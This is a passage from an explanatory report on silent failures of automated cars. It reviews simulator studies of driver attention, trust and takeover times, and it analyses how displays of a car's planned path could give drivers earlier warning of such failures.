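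The third drive included two failures in which the car swerved strongly into the next lane for about 20 seconds. Half the participants experienced them early in the drive and half late. Trust dropped by an average of 31 per cent after an early failure and 35 per cent after a late one, but the difference was not statistically significant. Participants were no better protected from the late failures, which came after a long reliable stretch.

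In the early-failure group, trust was already rising again 10 seconds after the second swerve ended and had fully recovered by the end of the drive. Participants also watched the road more after the failures began, but soon went back to their earlier habits. (The paper's conclusion reports the opposite change in monitoring, which contradicts its results.) Relaxing was reasonable if the car was working properly again, but premature if the fault was still there and had only stopped showing.

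These results concern a Level 3 system and swerves that anybody could see, so they probably understate the problem with silent failures. If an automated car's software fails to detect a broken-down vehicle on the hard shoulder but the car passes it safely, the driver counts the trip as another success. Drivers can lose trust only because of errors they notice, so a missed detection that happens to do no harm leaves their confidence intact or even increases it.

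In *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, an interviewed Tesla user gives an example of reliance on automation, describing how they forgot to nudge the steering wheel while listening to music or talking on the phone, until the car beeped and switched the automation off. The car can detect a missing nudge more easily than it can detect that a driver looking straight ahead has stopped expecting to intervene.

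### Not looking, not noticing and not acting

When an automated vehicle fails silently, the driver may not be looking at the road, may look without noticing the hazard, or may notice it and still not act. A remedy for one of these problems may do nothing for the others, although people often attribute all three to inattention.

Reminders can reduce the time drivers spend looking away. In Victor and colleagues' first experiment, which had no reminders, 11 of the 30 drivers looked away or closed their eyes for more than 8 seconds at some point, and one was asleep when the obstacle appeared. In the second experiment, with reminders and fuller instructions, none of the 16 looked away for that long.

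Looking away played some part in the crashes, although the paper's summary says that drivers crashed with their eyes on the obstacle. Among the trained drivers, about 38 per cent of those who crashed had glanced away during the last 5 seconds, compared with 7 per cent of those who did not crash. Pipkorn and colleagues also cite an analysis of the whole half-hour, in which 70 per cent of the drivers who crashed had paid little visual attention to the road ahead. Better reminders might have prevented some of these crashes, but they could not have helped the five drivers who hit the bag in the second experiment, because those drivers watched the road throughout the last 5 seconds.

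Some drivers looked at the obstacle and did not notice it. It first came into view on a bend, 14 seconds before the car reached it according to Victor and colleagues, or 11 according to Pipkorn and colleagues. The vehicle in front then hid it. Of the 21 drivers who crashed, 10 said they had not noticed the obstacle until the vehicle in front swerved, and another was unsure. Yet the videos show that all 11 were looking towards it when it first came into view.

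Psychologists call it inattentional blindness when someone fails to see a thing in plain view because their attention is elsewhere. Victor and colleagues consider this a possible explanation but think it more likely that the drivers were paying attention and predicted wrongly. Their interviews cannot show which explanation is right, since a person may also glimpse a bag and forget it because it did not seem important.

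A reminder to look ahead is of little use to a driver who is already doing so. Making the hazard more conspicuous might help, for example by framing it on a head-up display, but the software can only frame what it has detected. In the lorry example, it would therefore not frame the vehicle that poses the danger.

Other drivers noticed the hazard but hesitated to intervene. Three of the trained drivers who crashed said they had realised early that they needed to intervene, and 11 said they had realised too late. Pipkorn and colleagues found that drivers were visibly surprised earlier by the inflatable car than by the smaller bag, but put their hands on the wheel and steered at similar times for both.

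Lee and colleagues measured this gap between seeing and acting more directly. In a driving simulator at the University of Leeds, 48 people drove through a town at 30 mph (48 km/h), sometimes manually and sometimes with a hands-off Level 2 system. Pedestrians walked towards the road or oncoming cars turned across it, and an eye tracker recorded when the driver first looked at them.

In five of the six types of event, drivers looked at the hazard about equally early with the automation on or off. In the sixth, they looked earlier with it on, which the researchers suspect was chance. But when a pedestrian stepped out or a car turned across the road, drivers braked or steered 0.6 to 1.1 seconds later with the automation on. When a pedestrian approached from the left, manual drivers typically acted about half a second before the person stepped into the road, while drivers supervising the automation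 acted about 0.4 seconds after.

A lack of information about the car cannot easily explain that delay. The researchers had told participants that the system could not detect or respond to any hazard, and it never did, so participants had no reason to wait and see whether the car would brake. Lee and colleagues suggest that some may have waited anyway. Participants may also have needed time to move their hands to the wheel. Lee and colleagues cite an experiment in which drivers with their hands on the wheel reacted faster to a silent failure. But Victor and colleagues' drivers crashed about as often whether or not their hands were on the wheel, so hand position is unlikely to be the whole reason.

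Drivers who see a hazard but expect the car to deal with it need to know that it will not. General instructions given in advance were not enough for some of the Volvo drivers, who had taken the training up to two weeks before. A display of the planned path could show a driver that the car will not avoid a particular lorry while there is still time to brake. But Lee and colleagues' participants already knew that their car would not stop for anybody, and they still acted later than when they were driving themselves.

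## How well do drivers react when no warning comes?

In simulator experiments, nearly all drivers notice a silent failure once it changes how the car moves, and they usually respond within a few seconds. Whether that is soon enough depends largely on how quickly the failure develops.

### Steering failures, fast and slow

Mole and colleagues tested 20 staff and students at the University of Leeds and analysed the results of 19. Participants in a stationary simulator supervised an automated car as it drove round a bend at 29 km/h, on an empty road 3 metres wide. A few seconds into each 15-second run, the automation began to steer slightly too much or too little. Participants kept their hands loosely on the wheel and pulled a paddle behind it to take over.

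The researchers graded the failures by time to lane crossing. In the most severe failure, the car went straight instead of following the bend and would have left the road after 2.2 seconds if nobody had acted. The mildest drifts would have taken almost 20 seconds.

If people had a fixed reaction time, a failure that gave them an extra second would leave them an extra second of safety margin. If they always waited until the car was equally close to leaving the road, the margin would not grow at all. The participants did something in between. For each extra second available, they took 0.64 seconds longer to react and kept the other 0.36. On average, in seconds:

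time left at takeover = 0.33 + 0.36 × time to lane crossing when the failure began

In the 2.2-second failure, the average driver therefore took over after 1.1 seconds, with 1.1 seconds left. In a 4.7-second failure, the average driver took over after 2.7 seconds, with 2.0 seconds left. Mole and colleagues suggest that drivers may add up the error they see over time, so that a small drift lasting several seconds prompts a reaction just as a brief, large one does.

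In half the runs, participants also did a memory task. They listened to a stream of letters, pressed a button whenever they heard one of two target letters, and kept count of each. They reacted 0.19 seconds later on average with the task, even though it did not require them to look away. Their first steering correction was also about 12 per cent weaker than in equally urgent takeovers without the task, although the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 20 per cent.

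These effects were small compared with the ordinary variation in reactions. The researchers attributed about 61 per cent of the variation in safety margins to the same person reacting differently from one run to the next, and 35 per cent to differences between people. Selecting better drivers would therefore remove only part of the risk.

The participants left the road in 0.25 per cent of runs. To estimate how drivers would handle other failures, Mole and colleagues used their statistical model to simulate many drivers. Each simulated driver had an average response and a level of variability based on the differences among the real participants. The researchers counted a takeover as too late if it came less than half a second before the car would leave the road. For a failure that would take the car off the road in 2 seconds, 1.3 per cent of simulated takeovers were too late, or 4.4 per cent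 with the memory task.

The researchers also considered how quickly a car would leave its lane if it stopped steering in a bend on a real road. If the car starts in the middle of the lane, its centre crosses the edge after √(wR)/v seconds, where w is the lane width, R the radius of the bend and v the speed. This is 2.7 seconds on a gentle motorway bend at 113 km/h and 1.6 seconds on a rural bend at 97 km/h.

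They then added a one-second delay, because a review of announced takeovers had found that surprised drivers were about that much slower than drivers who had been through one before. With the delay, more than 75 per cent of failures in these bends ended with the car leaving its lane. By the formula above, the average driver on the motorway bend takes over with 1.3 seconds left, so the delay would leave only 0.3 seconds. Because the assumed delay comes from a different kind of takeover, the 75 per cent figure is better evidence of how little time drivers have to spare than of how often they would fail.

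### Looking away from the road

The memory task left participants free to watch the road. Louw, Kuo and colleagues (2019), in *Engaging in NDRTs affects drivers' responses and glance patterns*, studied what happens when drivers have something else to look at (an NDRT is a non-driving-related task). Thirty people supervised a Level 2 car on a simulated motorway at 113 km/h, with their hands off the wheel and feet off the pedals. In each of two 12-minute drives, the automation switched itself off six times and turned the steering wheel by 0.2 degrees. The car gave no audible warning, but a dashboard display showed that the automation was off.

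In both drives, participants read aloud words on roadside signs, which gave them a reason to look ahead. In one drive, they also played a game on a touchscreen in the centre console, finding the upward-pointing arrow in a grid as many times as they could.

Drivers took over after all 360 failures, but they took longer when playing the arrow game. The paper lists average times of 1.5 seconds with the game and 2.2 seconds without it, but these figures are probably swapped, because its text and conclusions report slower takeovers with the game. Drivers also took longer on straight sections (2.4 seconds) than on curves (1.5 seconds), where a car that stops steering is soon visibly pointing the wrong way.

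In 50 of the 356 cases with usable data, the driver took over but the centre of the car still crossed into another lane. This happened in 35 of the failures during the arrow game, about one in five, and in 15 of those without it, about one in twelve. Curves accounted for 32 of the 50 crossings, probably because the car needed more correction there, even though drivers reacted faster. Judged by reaction time alone, failures on curves would have looked safer.

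Louw and colleagues also found that, in the 10 seconds before a failure, drivers playing the game directed 34 per cent of their fixations at the road ahead and 50 per cent at the console. Drivers without the game directed 75 per cent at the road.

In the 2 seconds after a failure, the dashboard display's share of drivers' fixations rose from 9 to 25 per cent with the game and from 19 to 33 per cent without it. In the drive without the game, the road's share fell from 75 to 64 per cent. The researchers think drivers were checking whether the automation was still on, although some may have been looking at the steering wheel or their lap, which counted as part of the same area. If drivers were checking the display, they were looking away from the road just when they needed to steer, which is a reason to consider where a car shows its status as well as what it shows.

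### Braking when the car does not

In these steering experiments, the failure made the car move wrongly, but in the lorry example the car holds its course and speed, and the driver sees only that the lorry looks bigger as the car gets closer. *How Do Drivers Respond to Silent Automation Failures?* (Bianchi Piccinini, Lehtonen and colleagues, 2019) studied this second kind of failure, using data from 49 drivers in a moving simulator in Gothenburg.

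The participants followed a van at 100 km/h in two drives of about 25 minutes. In the first, they used plain cruise control, which only holds a set speed, so they had to do all the braking. In the second, they used adaptive cruise control, which also keeps a gap to the vehicle ahead, here 2.5 seconds. The van braked six times in each drive, and in the second drive the adaptive system did not respond the third and sixth times. Drivers steered throughout both drives, so they had more to do than at Level 2.

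Drivers braked significantly later when the adaptive system failed than they did with plain cruise control. With either system, they reacted sooner when the van braked harder. When asked afterwards what first alerted them to the failure, 27 drivers said the car had not braked or otherwise handled the situation as they expected, and 12 said they had got too close to the van. Nine had not noticed the failure.

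To explain the delay, Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues built models based on looming, the growth of an object's image in the eye as it gets closer. They measured looming as the image's rate of growth divided by its size. If a van's image is growing by a tenth of its size each second, the driver is about 10 seconds from hitting it at the current closing speed. The models work like this:

1. At each moment, take the looming the driver actually sees.
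2. Subtract the looming the driver expected to see. The difference is the prediction error.
3. Multiply the error by a number called the gain, which represents how strongly the driver responds to it, and add the result to a running total.
4. When the total reaches 1, the driver brakes.

The total A changes at the rate dA/dt = kε − m + noise, where k is the gain, ε is the prediction error and m is a small constant that stands for all other evidence about whether to brake. The noise makes reaction times vary.

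With plain cruise control, the model's driver expects no looming, so all the growth in the van's image counts towards the decision to brake. The researchers proposed two explanations for the delay with the adaptive system. In the looming prediction model, the driver expects the growth that would occur if the system were braking properly, and only growth beyond that counts. In the lower gain model, supervising the system has made the driver less alert, so the same growth counts for less.

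Looming is roughly the closing speed divided by the gap, so the errors in the looming prediction model add up over time to k × ln(expected gap ÷ actual gap), leaving aside m and the noise. With the gain (k) of 4.8 that the researchers estimated from the plain cruise control drive, the model predicts that the driver brakes when the gap is about 19 per cent smaller than expected.

Suppose the van brakes at 3.5 metres per second squared. With only the noise left out, the fitted values give a braking reaction after 2.8 seconds with plain cruise control. In the looming prediction model, a driver who expects the adaptive system to hold its 2.5-second gap exactly reacts after about 4.0 seconds when the system fails. In the lower gain model, the reaction to the failure comes after 4.5 seconds. A driver who never braked would hit the van after 6.3 seconds.

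The same calculation shows how dangerous it could be to expect the car to brake in the lorry example. A driver who expects nothing from the car would brake about 121 metres from the lorry, earlier than the working car, which would brake at 111 metres. A driver who expects the car to brake would wait until about 43 metres, 2.5 seconds after the working car would have started braking. Stopping in time would require braking within 2.3 seconds of that point, so this driver would hit the lorry at roughly 34 km/h. These figures are only illustrative, because the researchers fitted the model to a braking van rather than a stationary lorry.

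The experiment did not settle which explanation is right. The lower gain model did better on a standard score that favours a close fit and fewer adjustable numbers, mainly because it better reproduced how much reaction times varied. But the researchers had to re-estimate its gain from the failures themselves, whereas the looming prediction model predicted the average delay using only values from the plain cruise control drive. Most drivers' own accounts also fit a broken expectation. The researchers did not measure alertness, and they doubt that such a short drive reduced it. They say both explanations could be true.

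If drivers brake late because they expect the car to brake, a display showing that no braking is planned could remove much of the delay. But if they brake late because they are less alert, the display would first have to get their attention.

### Getting hands back on the wheel

Drivers who have decided to steer may still need to reach for the wheel. In *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction*, Paula, Bauder and colleagues (2023) measured how long this takes, to provide better figures for court experts who judge whether a driver could have avoided a crash. These experts use steering reaction times of 0.6 to 1.2 seconds, which come from manual driving.

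The researchers based their test on drives with Volkswagen's Travel Assist and Tesla's Autopilot in which the cars had crossed the centre line in tight bends. International rules cap the sideways acceleration that such systems may use at 3 metres per second squared, so a car that takes a bend too fast for that limit runs wide.

In the simulator, 32 people aged 24 to 46 experienced more than 8 kilometres of faultless automated driving before the car ran wide in a bend, towards oncoming traffic. When it crossed the centre line, a collision was 2.75 seconds away. One participant was steering manually through the bend and avoided the failure. The other 31 ended up in the oncoming lane, stayed there for 1.9 seconds on average, and got back less than a second before the cars would have met.

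All 31 drivers said they realised they needed to intervene when the car was close to the centre line or about to cross it. Until then, they had seen it handle every bend, and it gave no warning. The result shows that drivers who wait for visible proof of this failure will leave their lane, but not how much earlier someone who suspected a problem could have acted.

When the failure occurred, 29 of the 31 drivers had their hands on or between their knees, which the system allowed for up to 15 seconds at a time. Paula and colleagues started timing when the front tyre reached the centre line. Drivers took an average of 0.37 seconds to start moving their hands, then another 0.44 seconds to reach the wheel and turn it by the 5 degrees needed to override the system. Manual drivers don't have this second delay, called the hands-on time, because their hands are already on the wheel. Drivers reached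 their largest steering angle a further 0.65 seconds after overriding the system.

The three averages add up to about 1.5 seconds. The paper recommends a range of 1.18 to 1.74 seconds, calculated by adding up the lower limits and the upper limits of the 90 per cent confidence intervals for each stage. Those intervals describe uncertainty in the averages, so individual drivers' reaction times vary more widely than the range suggests.

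The system showed a warning only 0.35 seconds after the car crossed the line. By then, the average driver was already about to move their hands, so the warning came too late to have prompted the reaction. Half the participants had experience with driver assistance and had read a sheet about the system's limits. They did not react measurably faster than the others, but a test with only 16 people in each group could easily miss a modest difference.

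Paula and colleagues also describe earlier experiments that compared automated and manual driving. When a sudden crosswind pushed the car towards the oncoming lane, drivers using automation took 1.27 seconds to steer, compared with 0.69 seconds for manual drivers. In another experiment, the automation failed to respond to a braking vehicle ahead, and drivers braked 1.0 to 1.5 seconds later than in manual driving.

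The same 32 people also experienced a false alarm, in which the car displayed a collision warning, sounded a tone and braked for no reason while a lorry was behind it. To override the braking, drivers had to press the accelerator, but only seven did so before the car stopped. Another seven pressed the brake. This failure was not silent, but the warning was wrong and the correct response went against drivers' habits.

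### Steering together or taking turns

Drivers who steer along with the automation don't need time to put their hands back on the wheel. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of dividing the steering between the driver and the automation. Meaningful human control is the principle that people should keep control of automated systems and remain responsible for what those systems do.

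Under haptic shared control, the driver and the automation turn the wheel at the same time, and the driver can feel the automation pushing. Under traded control, only one of them steers at a time. A driver who applies more than a small force takes over completely, and the automation gradually resumes steering after the driver has eased off for more than a second.

The 24 participants, aged 23 to 36, wore virtual-reality headsets and overtook slower traffic on a two-way country road. The car's speed stayed at 50 km/h, so they could only steer. After one manual run, each did eight automated runs of less than two minutes, four with each type of control. At some point in every automated run, the car steered towards a motorcycle as if its software had not detected it, and would have hit the motorcycle if the driver had not intervened.

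George and colleagues report that drivers reacted sooner under shared control, by 1.33 standard deviations, which is large compared with the variation between runs. The minimum time to collision with the motorcycle was also longer, but only by 0.35 standard deviations, and drivers needed less peak force.

Part of the difference in reaction time may come from how the researchers measured it. Under shared control, they recorded a reaction when the driver's force on the wheel opposed the automation's. A driver who is holding the wheel still will resist as soon as the automation turns it, possibly before deciding to do anything. Time to collision does not depend on how a reaction is defined, so its smaller improvement is probably the better guide to how much safer shared control was.

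Drivers who reacted more slowly tended to feel more in control, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. The more the driver and the automation pushed against each other, the less drivers felt that the car understood them, and participants also complained that their intentions and the car's did not match. The researchers recommend that cars communicate their intentions through touch, sight or sound, but they did not test such a display. They consider the findings preliminary because the participants were few and similar to one another.

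### Why these times do not transfer directly to the road

Drivers in the experiments almost always intervened, but often too late to stay in their lane. Their reaction times are not directly comparable between experiments, because the researchers started timing at different points and the participants had different reasons to expect trouble.

| Experiment | Timing starts when | Failures per driver | Reasons to expect trouble |
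|---|---|---|---|
| Mole and colleagues | the steering error begins | 192, some very slight | an error in every run |
| Louw and colleagues | the automation switches off | 12 | told that the system would fail |
| Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues | the van begins to brake | 2 | not told, but the van had braked many times |
| Paula and colleagues | the tyre reaches the centre line | 1 in a bend | half had read about the system's limits |
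| George and colleagues | the automation begins to steer towards the motorcycle | 8 | told that the system might cause collisions |

A 1.5-second reaction leaves less room in Paula and colleagues' bend than in Louw and colleagues' experiment, because timing in the bend starts when the car is already leaving its lane.

People react faster when they expect a failure, as these experiments show. Louw and colleagues' drivers took 2.2 seconds to respond to the first failure of each kind in a drive but 1.6 seconds to respond to the third. Drivers in the Gothenburg simulator also braked sooner the second time the adaptive system failed. The drives in these experiments lasted about half an hour at most, but a driver on the road may meet a first failure after months of trouble-free use, which lowers vigilance and increases trust.

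The participants also differ from drivers in general. Most of those in the studies by Mole, Paula, George and their colleagues were in their twenties and thirties, and Paula and colleagues excluded people over 55 because they tend to react more slowly.

Some differences between simulators and real roads could make real drivers react faster. Mole and colleagues' simulator lacked motion and vehicle sounds, both of which can help a driver notice that something is wrong. Louw and colleagues suggest that real danger may keep people more alert, and that in cars that require hands on the wheel, drivers may find it easier to notice small steering errors. Still, both teams expect drivers to react more slowly on the road overall, and Mole and colleagues call the lane-departure rates in their simulator a best case.

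Work by Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much surprise slows drivers' reactions. A participant can be truly surprised only once, so they initially set the values in their models using the first braking event from each of five earlier experiments on manual driving. The models then predicted reactions 0.7 to 0.9 seconds slower than those of their own participants, who had practised. At 100 km/h, a car covers 19 to 25 metres in that time. Other differences between the experiments may explain part of the gap.

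## What does a forecasting interface show, and how much time can it gain?

Drivers in the silent-failure experiments could judge the automation only by how the car moved. A forecasting interface lets drivers judge it earlier by continuously showing the car's planned path or next manoeuvre. If the software has missed a stopped lorry, the driver can see, before the car should start braking, that no braking is planned. The time gained depends largely on the horizon, which is how many seconds ahead the displayed plan reaches.

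### From landing in fog to driving

Engineers first worked on this problem for aircraft. In *Aircraft Landing Display Apparatus*, a US patent first filed in 1968, Wilckens and Schattenmann (1974) complained that autopilots had reduced pilots to monitoring landings without the information they needed to do it. They wanted pilots to be able to take over and land safely in bad weather when the autopilot was wrong.

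Their display drew a channel, with a floor, a centre line and a wall on each side, along the route the aircraft should follow to the runway. The channel looks symmetrical only from the correct position. Its dots or lines stream outwards from the point the aircraft is heading for, so the pilot can see the direction of travel without reading a separate instrument. One version also coloured part of the screen according to the error in airspeed.

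Later designs had names such as "pathway-in-the-sky" (1983) and "tunnel-in-the-sky" (1984). Theunissen's *Integrated Design of a Pilot Vehicle Interface for 4-D Guidance and Navigation* describes one of them and points out a limit they share. An aircraft can be off its desired position because the pilot or autopilot has flown inaccurately, or because the positioning system reports the wrong place. The display shows only the difference between the desired and reported positions, so if the reported position is wrong, a pilot in fog could fly down the middle of the tunnel and still miss the runway.

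In *Visual Longitudinal and Lateral Driving Assistance in the Head-Up Display of Cars*, Tönnis, Lange and Klinker adapted the flight tunnel for manual driving. In a simulator, they drew a green bar on the road where the car would stop if the driver braked fully. A second version added lines from the bar to the car, outlining the area the car would cover. With the outlined path, the 27 participants drove an average of 0.15 metres from the centre of their lane, compared with 0.51 metres without a display. But they also exceeded the speed limit by an average of 8.8 km/h instead of 5.1. The researchers suspected that the path gave drivers a false feeling of safety and preferred the bar alone.

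That display calculated the path from the car's current speed and steering angle. In the lorry example, the display would look the same in a working car and a failing one until the working car started to brake. A display has to use the software's plan to show the difference sooner.

The driver's task also differs from the pilot's. A pilot can normally assume the tunnel is in the right place and checks whether the aircraft is leaving it. In most silent failures, the car accurately follows a wrong path, so the driver has to check the path itself.

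### How software turns a plan into a picture

In Autoware, an open-source driving system, the planned path is a series of points that the planning software sends to the controller. Each point has a position, a speed and an acceleration, according to Autoware's *Planning*. An older version also gave each point a time, a rate of turn and a wheel angle, and allowed up to 100 points.

Other software plans actions first and works out the positions from them. Alpamayo, a driving model from the chip company NVIDIA, produces an acceleration and a curvature for each of the next 64 tenths of a second, according to *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (2026). In its simplest form, the conversion to a path starts from the car's current position, heading and speed, and repeats three operations for each tenth of a second:

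1. Move the car along its heading by its speed × 0.1 seconds.
2. Turn the heading by the curvature × the distance just covered.
3. Change the speed by the acceleration × 0.1 seconds.

After 64 rounds, the path reaches 6.4 seconds ahead. A designer who wants a 3-second horizon can draw only the first 30 points. At a steady 100 km/h, the 30th point is 83 metres in front of the car.

The display also has to show the path that the controller will follow, or the driver will be checking a plan that the car won't carry out. This matters because the software may produce more than one path. *Beyond Waypoint Regression* (2026) notes that Alpamayo 1.5 can generate several possible paths for the same moment but gives no score for ranking them. The paper used the first path to measure the model's accuracy.

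A similar mismatch can arise between parts of the software. Earlier versions of openpilot, driver-assistance software from comma.ai, predicted where a human driver would go, and a second program worked out how to get the car there. The 2025 release notes for *openpilot 0.10* describe a model that instead predicts a path starting from the car's current position. In the standard driving mode, however, an older method still controls speed behind other vehicles. A drawing based only on the new model's path might therefore not show that the car is about to brake.

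The last step is to show the driver the path. Unlike a diagram on a dashboard screen, an augmented-reality head-up display has to line the path up with the real road. Vezzani, Strada and Bottino (2026), in *A Review of Automotive AR-HUD Interfaces Across Driver Roles and Vehicle Automation*, explain that this alignment requires tracking the driver's eyes, estimating the car's position and modelling the surroundings, while correcting for delays and changes in viewing angle. The system also needs calibrating for the curve of the windscreen and the distance between the driver's eyes.

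Small alignment errors matter because the distant road takes up so little of the view. For a driver whose eyes are 1.2 metres above the road, a point 83 metres ahead is 0.8 degrees below the horizon. If the car pitches by half a degree over a bump and the display does not correct for it, the end of the path will appear either 52 metres away or more than 200, depending on the direction of the pitch.

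The displays are also small. Vezzani and colleagues report that the field of view rarely exceeds 20 degrees, and that researchers study full-windscreen versions mainly in simulators. If the picture extends 10 degrees to each side, the path of a junction turn with a 15-metre radius leaves it after about 5 metres. A simulated full-windscreen display can therefore show a turn that a smaller, real display would cut off.

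### Three designs

Toyota's continuous trajectory pointers appear in a small diagram on a head-up display. The diagram shows the front of the car between two white lines that represent the edges of its lane. Above the car, three markers show how far to the left or right it will be in 1, 2 and 3 seconds.

The markers form a straight column when the car plans to hold its position in the lane. If it plans to start steering around an obstacle in 3 seconds, the furthest marker moves sideways first. The middle marker follows a second later, and the nearest one a second after that. When the software detects an object on the road, a yellow triangle also appears 8.2 seconds before the car would hit the object. If the software misses the object, the markers stay in their column and no triangle appears, as on an empty road.

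In the test, the markers showed only sideways position. They would help a driver notice that the car is not going to steer around the lorry, but they would look the same whether or not it was going to brake in its lane. The working car brakes in the lorry example, so only the missing triangle would reveal the failure.

The shared intended pathway, designed by researchers in Australia, shows the car's planned speed by colouring its path on the road ahead green for accelerating, yellow for cruising and red for braking. If a stopped lorry is in the way, a red path is therefore reassuring, and a yellow or green one means that the driver should intervene. Drivers used to red brake lights may find this natural, but others could take red as a warning.

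The instructions to participants in the first test were also partly unclear. They defined green as maintaining speed or accelerating, and yellow as neither accelerating nor braking, so a steady speed fitted both colours.

The researchers tested the design with still photographs, so they did not establish when the path should change colour. If the whole path turns red only when braking begins, the driver learns of the braking no earlier than by feeling the car slow down. openpilot's screen instead shades each part of the path according to the acceleration planned for that point. Braking due to start in 3 seconds can then appear at the far end of a 3-second path and move towards the car.

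The 2026 design from Wang and colleagues in Guangzhou shows the car's planned path as a semi-transparent green line on the road, reaching 3 to 5 seconds ahead. At 100 km/h, that would be 83 to 139 metres. A shaded stopping zone beside the line shows the car's current margin for braking or steering. The path avoids the hazard when the system is working, but can run straight through it in a silent failure. The researchers also tested boxes around detected objects, alone and together with the path.

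Wang and colleagues created the failures by editing the graphics, for example by drawing the path through a pedestrian. Every driver therefore saw the same error, but they did not test the display with output from real planning software that had missed someone.

A stopping zone can mislead a driver about how much time is left. If it marked only the distance needed for hard braking at 8 metres per second squared, which is 48 metres at 100 km/h, its far edge would touch the lorry at the last moment when the driver could brake and still stop in time. A useful zone would also need to include the distance the car covers while the driver reacts, which at that speed is 28 metres for each second.

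### How many seconds the driver gains

Suppose the car is again travelling at 100 km/h towards the stopped lorry, but nothing hides the lorry and a working car would detect it from far away. The working car would start braking at a time to collision of 4 seconds. If the display shows the planned path 3 seconds ahead, this braking first appears at the far end of the path at a time to collision of 7 seconds, when the lorry is 194 metres away, whereas in the failing car it never appears.

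As calculated earlier, a driver without the display has about 2.3 seconds between the moment the car fails to slow and the last chance to brake, 1.7 seconds before impact. With the display, the first sign comes at 7 seconds, which leaves about 5.3. In general:

time to act = T + H − v/2a

This is the earlier formula with the horizon, H, added. As before, T is the time to collision at which a working car starts to brake, v is the speed, and a is the hardest possible braking.

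The additional 3 seconds also give the driver time to check whether the car will brake. A working car sometimes brakes late, and its braking would then appear late on the display too. A driver who waits one second for it to appear still has 4.3 seconds to act, compared with 1.3 seconds for a driver without the display who waits one second for the car to slow.

Even a small part of that gain could prevent a crash. In the earlier calculation based on Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues' model, a driver who expected the car to brake reacted about 0.2 seconds too late to stop before hitting the lorry. But the display would help this driver only by changing what they expected the car to do.

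The driver gains the full 3 seconds only if the working car plans its braking at least 3 seconds before it starts to brake. Some software may not plan braking that early, even if the displayed path extends far enough. If the braking enters the plan only 1 second before it starts, the driver gains 1 second and has 3.3 seconds to act.

The display must also show planned speed, because the path's length tells the driver very little about braking. At a time to collision of 6 seconds, a 3-second plan for the working car would include 1 second of braking. At 3.5 metres per second squared, that shortens the 83-metre path by less than 2 metres. From the driver's seat, the end of the path moves by about a fiftieth of a degree, which is close to the limit of normal eyesight. A change of colour at the far end of the path would be much easier to see.

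Waiting for the path to run into the lorry is not enough either. A constant-speed path with a 3-second horizon reaches the lorry only 3 seconds before impact, a second after the working car would have braked. A driver who waits for this has 1.3 seconds to act, less than a driver without a display who notices 4 seconds before impact that the car has not slowed. With a 5-second horizon, the path reaches the lorry 5 seconds before impact and leaves 3.3 seconds to act. A longer path therefore helps even if it does not show speed, but it helps less than an equally long path that does show speed.

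The hazard also has to be visible early enough. In the original example, a van hid the lorry until it was 150 metres away, or 5.4 seconds from impact. Neither the driver nor a working car could have reacted before then. The display could therefore reveal the missing braking 5.4 seconds before impact instead of 4, which would leave the driver 3.7 seconds to act. That is a gain of 1.4 seconds rather than 3. In practice the gain would be slightly smaller, because even a working car needs a moment to detect the lorry and change its plan.

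These figures apply only if the driver is looking at the display and the road when the error first appears. A driver who looks up 2 seconds later loses 2 of the 3 extra seconds.

Lengthening the horizon could give the driver more time. Alpamayo's full 6.4-second plan would first show the missing braking 10.4 seconds before impact, when the lorry is 289 metres away. But the driver could notice the failure that early only if a working car would detect a stationary lorry at that distance and plan to brake for it. Otherwise, a working car would show the same path. The far end of a longer path is also more likely to change for good reasons, because other road users have more time to do something unexpected.

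### Which failures the path can expose

A displayed plan gives early notice only of errors already in the plan. The table assumes that the display draws the path in the correct place on the road and shows the planned speed, and that the driver is watching.

| Failure | What the driver sees | Does the path expose it in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| The software misses an object | The path runs through the object or shows no braking for it | Yes |
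| The software detects an object but predicts its movement wrongly | The path crosses the place the object is moving towards | Yes, if the driver predicts the movement correctly |
| The software misjudges the lane or the car's position | The path leads out of the real lane | Yes on the road, but often not in a diagram |
| The car does not follow a sound plan | The path looks safe while the car moves away from it | No |
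| The plan changes at the last second | The path looks safe until it changes | No, or too late to help |

In the Tempe crash, the software had detected the woman but mispredicted her movement, an error that is harder to spot than a missed lorry. Until shortly before impact, a path drawn on the road would have passed in front of her, and an operator would have had to work out that she was about to walk into it. If the display had used red for braking, the operator might also have thought the car was slowing for her, when it was slowing for its right turn.

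In the same crash, the software changed its plan too late. A display could have shown its planned path around the woman for only about a third of a second before that plan failed.

Abrupt changes are a known weakness of systems that rely on a single neural network. *Don't Shake the Wheel* (2025) proposes a method that matches each new set of candidate paths against the car's previous ones. It compares two paths by their Hausdorff distance, which is the largest distance from any point on either path to the nearest point on the other. This matching reduces sudden changes, which should also make a displayed path easier to follow. But designers cannot remove every jump, since a car that has just detected a lorry must change its plan quickly.

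When the software misjudges the lane, the type of display affects whether the driver can see the error on it. At Mountain View, a path drawn from the car onto the real road could have shown the Tesla heading into the triangular area between the lanes, if the plan already contained the error. In a diagram like Toyota's, the white lines show the lane as the software has detected it. If the software has followed the wrong marking, the diagram can show the car centred between lines that are in the wrong place. This is much like the pilot's problem in the fog, except that a driver can usually look out and see the real lane.

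A path display can mislead drivers when the fault is in control. Suppose the steering motor delivers too little force in a bend and the car drifts outwards. The planning software starts each new path from the car's latest position, so the display keeps showing a smooth return to the middle of the lane, which the car never makes. The driver would do better to watch the car's movement. Wang and colleagues' experiment left out pure control errors, so it cannot show how drivers would respond to a misleading display of this kind.

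### Why the driver must compare the path with the road

If the car has not recognised that its planned path leads into a lorry, it cannot highlight the conflict on the display or issue a takeover request. The path looks as normal as one along an empty road, so the driver has to see the lorry, recognise that the path does not allow for it, and act.

In *HMI for anticipation of upcoming curvature in automated lateral control*, Rittger, Wiedemann and colleagues argued against displays that show how reliable the automation is, such as a "health bar" or a worried face. These displays mostly depend on the car's assessment of its own abilities, and the researchers expected drivers to have most trouble when that assessment misses a failure. They proposed showing the shape of the bend the car has detected, so drivers could compare it with the bend in front of them.

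Two studies on German roads each had 24 participants who believed that the car was steering itself. A trained driver was actually steering, but participants wore a hat with a cover on one side that hid the driver from them. In the first study, participants approaching a bend pressed a button whenever they would have looked at a forecasting display. Most did so for most bends, though fewer did for the widest motorway bends. A gong announced each bend, which may have made them feel obliged to respond.

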